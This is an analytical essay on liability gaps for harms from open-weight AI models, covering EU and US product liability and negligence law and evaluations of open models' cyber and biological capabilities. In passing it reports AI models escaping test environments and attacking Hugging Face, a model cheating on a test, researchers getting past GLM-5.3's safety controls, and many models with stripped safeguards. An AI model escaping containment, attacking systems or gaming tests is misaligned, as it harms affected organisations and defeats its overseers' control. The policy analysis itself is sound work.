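# Liability gaps for serious harms from freely released AI models

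## Free release of model weights, and how the law makes someone pay for harm

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such models, usually free of charge. Liability law determines when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. Several liability rules, some in force and some only proposed, exempt software that people give away outside commercial activity. Someone badly hurt through a freely released model might therefore be unable to make anyone pay. How often that would happen depends partly on these exemptions and partly on features of open-weight models that would make it hard for a victim to win a claim even without an exemption.

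### What a downloader gets

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan for a long series of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that overlay the architecture to produce an output from an input. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing the weights, but copying them costs no more than copying any other file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the software developer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

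Running a model that large takes data-centre hardware, but smaller models need far less. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that one of OpenAI's open-weight models fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points to tools such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on consumer machines, where no cloud provider can observe them.

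The simplest thing a downloader can do with the weights is run the model privately, which lets a clinic or a law firm keep confidential records on its own computers. A downloader can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), perhaps to handle a minority language or to take medical notes, and can publish the resulting derivative model. A business that builds the model into its own product or service is an integrator. Others rent out access to the model. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. These freedoms are why the releaser (the person or organisation that first publishes the weights) has so many defenders. More than 250 organisations signed Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which defends open release on grounds of cost, competition and independence from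 a few suppliers.

### What the releaser gives up

Customers use Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's models over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and filter both requests and answers. It can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and whose release OpenAI had no way of reversing.

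Released weights can be only partly recalled. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a releaser can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release the company could neither add protections nor revoke access, and the signatories of the industry letter also accept that weights pass beyond the developer's control.

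The organisation that made the model also loses the ability to monitor its use, because a model on a private machine sends nothing back. This will matter in court as well as in the laboratory, because the records that might show who asked a model for what often will not exist, or will be on the wrongdoer's own computer.

Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, are separate programs that a downloader can leave switched off. Others come from training, as when a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo them. Gomes objects that companies expose closed models to the same attack when they let customers fine-tune them. This is true, but a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the job, refuse it or withdraw the resulting model, and a developer that has released the weights can do none of these things.

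The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a later user to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues found mixed results. Filtering out whole scientific fields seems to produce lasting ignorance of them, but filtering does not durably teach a model to behave in a particular way, such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to apply the method to gpt-oss did not work. They think enough further training will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it laborious.

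A releaser can therefore do little to prevent harm after publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the irreversibility of release. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should follow an actor's actual knowledge and control, and should not require developers to police what strangers do later. This seems a fair objection to duties of continuous supervision, but it is less persuasive against duties about the release itself, because the developer had full control at that moment and chose to give it up.

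### Free, open-source and noncommercial

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, and an exemption can turn on the difference.

A model is "free of charge" if nobody has to pay to download it, regardless of the publisher's wealth or motives. For example, Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, gives away its Llama models.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is "open-source" only if anyone is free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Llama does not meet this definition. The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* objects that Meta restricted commercial use by some users and ruled out certain purposes altogether. The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* similarly restricts some commercial use. It grants broad rights free of charge, but a business that sells access to language models and takes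 in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Even a fully permissive licence may not make a release open-source. OpenAI has released some of its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the Open Source Initiative reserves the term "open-source weights" for releases that also include the training code and detailed information about the training data, and most releasers publish neither.

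Whether a release is "noncommercial" depends on the setting in which someone supplies the model. Under the articles of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which governs defective products, a supply can count as commercial even when nobody pays for it. The preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), gives the example of goods that a firm hands out in a sponsoring campaign. It treats software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data and uses them for more than improving the software. Supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle noncommercial.

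So a student who posts a small model under a permissive licence probably satisfies all three descriptions, while Moonshot, which gives K3 away and also sells access to it, clearly satisfies only the one about price. It is harder to say whether a company's free release counts as commercial when the company hopes it will bring in customers for something else. No court has yet had to decide this, because the directive covers only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Some licences allow downloaders to make only noncommercial use of a model, but this restricts the downloader and does not make the releaser's own conduct noncommercial.

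### How the law shifts a loss

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, the cost of a harm can stay with the victim, or it can pass to the community as a whole or to whoever was responsible. Tort law is the branch of law that passes it to the person responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensating people for injuries, deterring harmful conduct, and punishing wrongdoers. Compensation and deterrence matter most in judging an exemption for free software, and a policy can achieve one without the other. For example, a public fund might pay every victim in full without making any developer more careful, while a fine might make developers careful but leave victims with nothing.

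The most familiar route to compensation is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone has been negligent. The victim must show that the driver owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. In a case against an AI developer, much of the argument would be about what a careful developer would have tested, filtered or held back before release.

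Under strict liability, people can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. In many American states, for example, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the owner had good reason to think the dog was gentle and kept it on a lead.

Product liability is the form of strict liability that matters most for software. If a new kettle's handle comes off and the boiling water scalds someone, the victim must show that the kettle was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In the European Union, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. In the United States, the claimant generally must also show that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products. Someone who releases a model for free could therefore argue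 that they did not sell it, even where no statute exempts them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for holding commercial sellers strictly liable is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured consumer can. This reasoning supports exempting a student who releases a small model from strict liability, but it does not obviously support exempting a large company that chooses to give its model away.

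Each of these routes also requires causation. The claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach or the defect. If a driver neglects a broken brake light and hits a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car, the driver's carelessness did not cause the collision, because a working brake light would not have prevented it. The claimant must normally also show that the connection was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen this sort of injury. For open-weight models, the but-for test is similar to what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If an attacker could have had the same help from another model, the releaser will argue that its own model made no difference. A court that looked at each release separately might excuse all of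 them, even though Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

### Four ways to go unpaid

A liability gap exists when no one is both legally liable for a harm and able to pay for it. For example, someone might download a model, train it to stop refusing harmful requests and use it to help shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient might die as a result. The patient's family could go uncompensated for any of four reasons.

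1. No rule makes anyone liable. A statute may exempt the releaser, or a court may decide that the releaser owed the patient no duty.
2. The proof fails. The family may be unable to show which model the attacker used, what was wrong with it, or that a more careful release would have prevented the death.
3. The family cannot reach the defendant. The attacker may be anonymous, or the releaser may be in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment.
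4. The defendant cannot pay. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof: the family wins, and there are too few assets and too little insurance to collect from.

European legislators evidently saw these as separate problems, because they wrote separate provisions for them. The directive requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Importers are liable when the manufacturer is outside the Union. If the liable parties are insolvent, member states may, but need not, pay victims from compensation schemes.

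An exemption for free software directly creates only the gap in which no rule makes anyone liable. The other obstacles, such as an attacker who can't be found or a releaser who can't pay, exist without it, but the exemption can make them matter more. If the exempt releaser was the only defendant who could be found and could pay, the family is left to pursue an attacker it may never find. If the exemption removes only strict liability, the family can still sue the releaser for negligence, but must also prove carelessness. Sometimes an exemption makes no difference to the family's compensation, because an integrator is liable for the same harm and can pay, or because the weights came from an anonymous account with no assets behind it and the family would have gone unpaid under any rule.

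## What freely released models can do, and the harms recorded so far

How badly an open-source exemption can hurt victims depends on what people can do with the models it covers. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones, and government evaluators had found that some open-weight models could carry out much of a simulated cyberattack without human help. The published evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and there is hardly any on chemical weapons. Few actual harms have been recorded, partly because it is hard to work out which model an attacker used.

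### The gap between open and closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It took an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparing models over time, then found the first publicly available closed model to have reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

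Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete. All these figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the most capable model in existence is probably longer.

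Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and GLM from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). In the United States, Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released weights. These developers are substantial businesses. Z.ai, for example, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value was about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. A victim in the United States or France might find it harder to enforce a judgment against such a company than to find out whether it could pay.

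### Cyberattacks in the laboratory

Cyber capability is the best-studied danger. In the summer of 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of the cyber capabilities of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking cryptography. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that required more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before.

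AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

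The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the narrower skill of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It used ExploitBench, which is built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must write the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to a limited group, reached 57%.

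The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, which the strongest closed models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, K3 typically reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-protected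 bank.

A few weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past those controls in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They published the work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), they also found that the model produced nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview, with 50 in 410 attempts compared with 56.

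Independent testers also found GLM-5.3 stronger than earlier open-weight models, but they put it further from the leaders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports this gap on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios that drew on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined drew on code the model had memorised. Such results may therefore overstate how well a model would do on programs it has never seen.

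### Biology and chemistry

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a set of sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would have scored as highly as a correct one. The test therefore doesn't show whether the answers would be useful.

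The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI concluded GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. SaferAI also concluded that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Doing well on such tasks is far from enough to produce a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

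CAISI's report covers chemistry only through general science exams. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on one set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. This suggests that open-weight models can answer textbook chemistry questions nearly as well as closed ones. The exams do not measure whether either kind of model would help someone make a nerve agent.

### Altered models, and the risk that a release adds

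Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and many people have done so and shared the results. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

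Hugging Face had about 3.3 million public models in November, so the altered ones made up perhaps one in 500. A tag doesn't show how people use a model, and as Stokel-Walker points out, someone who strips out the safeguards hasn't necessarily designed the model for attacks. Still, because other people have already altered these models, a would-be attacker doesn't need to know how. A victim who later tries to sue may also have to identify the person who altered the model.

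A dangerous model may add little marginal risk. Assessing marginal risk requires specifying an attacker and a goal, then asking what that attacker could have achieved without the release, using a search engine, an older open-weight model, or a closed model whose safeguards they could get around. Any help the release gives defenders counts in its favour.

The release of GLM-5.3 probably gave some help to petty criminals who wanted to break into people's computers through their browsers but could not write an exploit. They had few good alternatives in September 2026, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 had failed against Claude, and Kimi K3 had never succeeded in running an attacker's code in the government tests. The release would have helped an intelligence agency much less if it already employed people to write exploits.

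Several things reduce the danger even when a criminal uses the model. Anthropic's test used known flaws, and updating a browser would have protected against many of them. Defenders could also use the model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it launched a service that uses the model to search code for weaknesses, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

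The answer also changes over time. Once two or three other open-weight models can write the same exploits, the criminal no longer needs GLM-5.3. A court might therefore find that the release made the difference in an attack from September 2026 but not in an identical attack a year later, although Z.ai's conduct was the same in both cases. This seems an odd way to decide which victims get paid, but it follows from the but-for test.

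### What has actually happened

Sexual imagery is the harm most clearly connected to open-weight models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, to make obscene images of children. The charge does not prove that he did so, but prosecutors can rarely even name the model involved. In June 2026 the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools for making fake nude pictures of senior American politicians. Such images can do their victims serious and lasting harm, but many of the proposed AI liability laws address death and damage on a far larger scale.

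Fraud is much harder to trace, because a scam email looks the same whether a closed model, an open-weight model or a person wrote it. Nobody can reliably say what share of AI-assisted fraud involves open-weight models. The share may be large, but a victim would need evidence about a particular message, which an overall estimate would not provide.

The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed, and one of the most striking incidents involved closed models. In July 2026 Hugging Face confirmed that an AI agent had attacked it, as Fadilpašić reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026). The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI had not published their weights, so an exemption for free software would not have affected a claim against the company. The defenders used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Independent researchers reported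 that summer that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, had also escaped from a test environment.

Two incidents in November 2026 involved malware distributed as AI models, but neither shows harm caused by an open-weight model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes model files containing hidden software that lets an intruder control the computer. People downloaded them 2,428 times, but a download is not a confirmed infection, and the harmful part was ordinary malware packed in with the model. The other incident involved fake models that stole passwords and keys. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the agent that built them ran on GPT-5.4, a closed model, and that investigators found no real victim.

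On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious deliberate attack to the model. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models, but reconsidered later that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), in response to a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, which people had begun to call "Black October". These disclosures are good reason to worry about AI and security in general, but they are weaker evidence about open weights, because the disclosure of a flaw does not show which model, if any, found it, or whether anyone has used it to do harm.

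None of this evidence confirms a death or serious physical injury caused with an open-weight model. Such harm could have gone unrecorded. If someone had planned a poisoning with a model on their own laptop, the police might have had no reason to look there. For now, the case for worrying about catastrophic harm rests on forecasts and on what the models can do in tests.

The most systematic attempt at such a forecast is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. The paper treats the first major terrorist attack carried out with AI as still to come and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. It offers nine falsifiable predictions about how a cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, and two hypothetical scenarios.

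These predictions could matter in court if such an attack happened, though they are not evidence that one is likely in any given year. A releaser sued for negligence may argue that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm, and each detailed warning researchers publish weakens that argument. The study's focus on several parties' mistakes also suggests that a victim might be able to sue more than one party, including some that an exemption for the releaser would not protect.

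## What the open-source exemptions take away from a victim

The most important open-source exemption already enacted is Article 2(2) of the European Union's new product liability directive, which excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". A releaser who qualifies faces no strict liability under the directive, and the victim also loses several rules that make a claim easier to prove. The victim can still sue for negligence under national law, and can still use the directive against a business that built the free model into a product. How much the exemption takes away from a victim depends mostly on the kind of harm. The family of someone killed by a malfunctioning model may lose a strong claim, but a company whose computers were wrecked loses nothing, because the directive would not have compensated it anyway.

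### Who is exempt, and from when

According to its preamble, the European Union's exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. Many open-weight models might not meet the preamble's description of open-source software, which requires openly shared source code and the freedom to use, modify and redistribute it.

The open-source exemption in Article 2(2) largely restates, for software, a limit that the directive applies to every product. Manufacturers are liable only for products they have placed on the market or put into service, and the definitions of both terms require a commercial activity. A noncommercial releaser who did not qualify for the exemption would therefore probably escape strict liability anyway. If legislators deleted the exemption, a student who posted a model for free would still have a complete defence. The main difference is that the student would have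 to prove that the release was noncommercial.

Most disputes will therefore be about what counts as commercial. Besides the tests of price and personal data described earlier, the preamble provides that neither contributing to free software nor posting it on an open repository is commercial supply, unless the posting is itself part of a commercial activity. A company that gives its weights away can argue that it charged nothing, collected no personal data and used an open repository. A claimant can reply that free supply can still be commercial, and that the company sells access to the same model or hopes the release will win customers. Companies make nearly all of the strongest open-weight models, so the answer will determine whether the exemption covers most of them or hardly any.

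The cut-off for the new rules is 8 December 2026. Many guides give 9 December, which was the date in the text before a correction in May 2026. A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it commercially in the Union, so models that companies released there commercially before the cut-off, perhaps including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, stay under the old directive of 1985. According to the preamble to the new rules, the old law left it uncertain what a "product" was. A business that substantially modifies one of these models and then supplies the result commercially counts as a manufacturer, so the modified model could come under the new rules even if the original does not.

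Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland were among twelve states with drafts, France had only a working group and consultations, and Spain had made no known progress. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in October, with an express exemption for open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the exemption is meant to keep incalculable liability risks from stifling innovation in the open-source community. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*,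 found on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a late state the old national law will apply for the time being.

States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows them to. But the preamble limits this ban to matters within the directive's scope, and exempt software is outside that scope. A national parliament could therefore argue that it is free to impose its own strict liability on noncommercial releasers, though Germany has not tried to do so.

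### What the exemption removes

Suppose a university group builds a model that sets the dose on an insulin pump and publishes it free of charge under an open-source licence. A man with diabetes installs it at home, it gives him far too much insulin, and he dies. If a company had sold the same model, his widow could probably have relied on the directive. She probably can't rely on it against the university group, and she loses four things as a result.

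The victim loses strict liability, so she would have to prove that someone had been careless. Even under strict liability, the company would have had some defences. For example, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has ruled out this defence. Shrishak (2023), in *Product Liability Directive*, worries that this defence gives AI companies a reason to neglect safety research, since they hold most of the data and computing power that such research needs.

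The widow loses a right to evidence. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. The court can also require the evidence to be presented in a form the claimant can understand. Reed Smith calls this a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. The widow would need this right even though she can download an open-weight model's weights herself, because the weights are only a long list of numbers and don't reveal what tests the developers ran or whether a colleague warned them about overdoses.

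She also loses the presumptions of defect and causation. A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A fatal dose from a pump in ordinary use looks like an obvious malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the death if the death is typical of such a defect. The company could try to rebut both presumptions, but with them the widow might win without anyone explaining why the model set that dose.

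In less obvious cases, a claimant can ask for the presumption available when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst called this provision a "loose cannon" because it is hard to predict how national courts will apply it (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*). Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive" difficulty, but it isn't clear that the directive allows this.

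Finally, the victim loses the rule that a manufacturer cannot contract out of its liability to an injured person. Open-source licences routinely disclaim all liability, and commercial terms are often little better. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI all disclaimed most kinds of damages. Outside the directive, national law decides whether a disclaimer is valid. This is probably the least important of the four losses, because a disclaimer would not normally bind someone who never agreed to the licence, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that runs on a free model.

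All of these rules are most useful when a model malfunctions, and would help much less if someone had deliberately misused it, as in the earlier example of an attacker who strips out a model's safeguards and shuts down a hospital's computers. Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, so blaming the attacker would not help the releaser. But the patient's family would first have to show that the model was defective, which courts judge partly by foreseeable use. The preamble extends foreseeable use to some misuse, but its examples, a machine operator who loses concentration and children, are very different from retraining a model to attack a hospital.

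The releaser could also argue that the model became defective only after release, when the attacker altered it. This is a defence unless the alteration was within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive's definition, a manufacturer controls any modification it authorises or consents to, and an open licence authorises anyone to modify the model. Taken literally, this could make a commercial releaser liable for what strangers do to its weights. A court would probably reject that reading, but none has ruled on this yet. In deliberate attacks, the exemption mostly removes a claim that the family would have struggled to win.

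### Losses the directive would not cover anyway

Some losses fall outside the directive even if the releaser is plainly a commercial manufacturer:

- Losses suffered by businesses and public bodies. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The hospital could recover nothing for its ruined computers or cancelled operations. Even a self-employed person cannot claim for equipment used only for work, or for data used partly for work.
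- Purely financial loss. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the example of flawed investment software that reduces someone's assets. A person who sends their savings to a fraudster is in much the same position.
- Invasion of privacy and discrimination, which do not trigger liability by themselves.
- Distress that falls short of medically recognised damage to psychological health. A person shown in a fake nude image might be humiliated and frightened and still not meet this standard.
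- Theft of data. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal files, but not a leak, and there may be nothing to compensate if the owner has a free backup.

These limits matter a great deal for catastrophic harm. If a cyberattack caused a billion dollars of damage, most of the losses would probably fall on businesses, which would have no claim under the directive even if the exemption were abolished. If an attack killed a hundred people, the directive would cover the deaths, and the exemption could leave the families much worse off, provided they could show that a defect was to blame.

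### What a victim can still use

The directive leaves other national claims intact, so the widow can sue the university group for negligence. She would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, such as testing the model on patients whose blood sugar was already low. The European Law Institute notes that the EU has not harmonised negligence law for personal injury, so her chances would vary from country to country. It adds that a negligence claim might rest on a breach of the EU AI Act, though that Act also has open-source exceptions.

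The European Commission had planned to make such claims easier. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product liability reform. As Fernandez explains, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's breach of a duty of care had caused the AI system's harmful output, though claimants would still have had to show the breach.

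The proposal stalled while the product liability directive went ahead, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal is worst for people suing a releaser covered by the open-source exemption, because they also lack the similar help that the directive gives people suing a commercial manufacturer. The loss is smaller than it may seem. Many general-purpose models would not have counted as high-risk systems, so the disclosure rule would not have covered them.

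The victim's other main option is to sue an integrator. If a pump company had built the university's model into its pump, the widow could have held the company strictly liable for the model's defects. PwC's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* reports that the German bill likewise exempts the noncommercial developer but not the manufacturer that uses the software.

The exemption still deprives the victim of a second defendant. Bertuzzi gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone because of a defective AI model. Normally the company that made the model would be liable alongside the car manufacturer, but if the model was free software supplied noncommercially, only the car manufacturer would be liable. This matters most if the manufacturer is a start-up that has gone bankrupt. In the original example there is no integrator, because the man installed the model himself.

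### The position in the United States

American law has no general exemption for open-source software, but its strict product liability also applies only to commercial sellers. Most states take this rule from the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. The third *Restatement* (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and model weights are not obviously tangible.

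That last obstacle is weakening. The European Law Institute reports that American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, and that people have filed thousands of lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the dangers. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him to do it. Few of these cases have reached a final appeal, and many have settled.

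Meta and YouTube let most people use their platforms for free, so the *K.G.M.* verdict suggests that a claim can succeed even when the product costs nothing. But both companies earn a great deal from advertising to their users and run their platforms on their own servers. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a nonprofit that published weights and earned nothing from them.

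An American victim of a noncommercial release would probably be able to sue only for negligence, as in Europe. But US courts give claimants broad access to a defendant's documents in ordinary civil cases, while a European victim of an exempt release gets only the disclosure that national procedure allows.

### The dispute over powerful AI

European negotiators agreed on the product liability directive on 14 December 2023. That day, Shrishak welcomed its exemption for free software in a statement for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, because it would help free software flourish and let developers contribute without worrying about liability. The same statement criticised the directive for leaving the burden of proof on victims, so the support for the exemption did not come from sympathy for AI companies.

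Two weeks earlier, Fernandez had argued on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, that liability should cover both commercial and noncommercial open-source AI. The Institute wanted the AI Liability Directive to include this coverage and strict liability for general-purpose systems. It feared that the exemption in the product liability directive would set a precedent.

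Fernandez gave three reasons. "Open source" had no settled meaning for AI, so companies could use the label to avoid scrutiny. People who publish a model's weights cannot recall them or stop others from removing the safeguards. And exempting some developers would put their competitors at a disadvantage.

The worry about labels is a reason for a better definition, and the directive's commercial-activity test may partly address it. The Institute described Meta's Llama 2 as commercial even though Meta did not generally sell it, and a court that agreed would not exempt such a release. The point about competition also applies most strongly to companies. Only the argument from irreversible risk clearly supports covering a releaser with no commercial motive, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous if a charity publishes it.

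The Institute was willing to accept a narrow exemption for academic researchers who kept the weights secure and did not pass their models to third parties. The exemption would have protected research on powerful models but not their open release, since publishing the weights gives them to third parties.

The two organisations seem to have had different people in mind. A volunteer who writes a small free program usually reaches consumers through some company's product, and that company is liable if the software is defective. A powerful open-weight model can injure a stranger without going through another company's product. That is a good reason to treat its releaser differently from the volunteer, but it doesn't settle how powerful a model must be before the different treatment applies.

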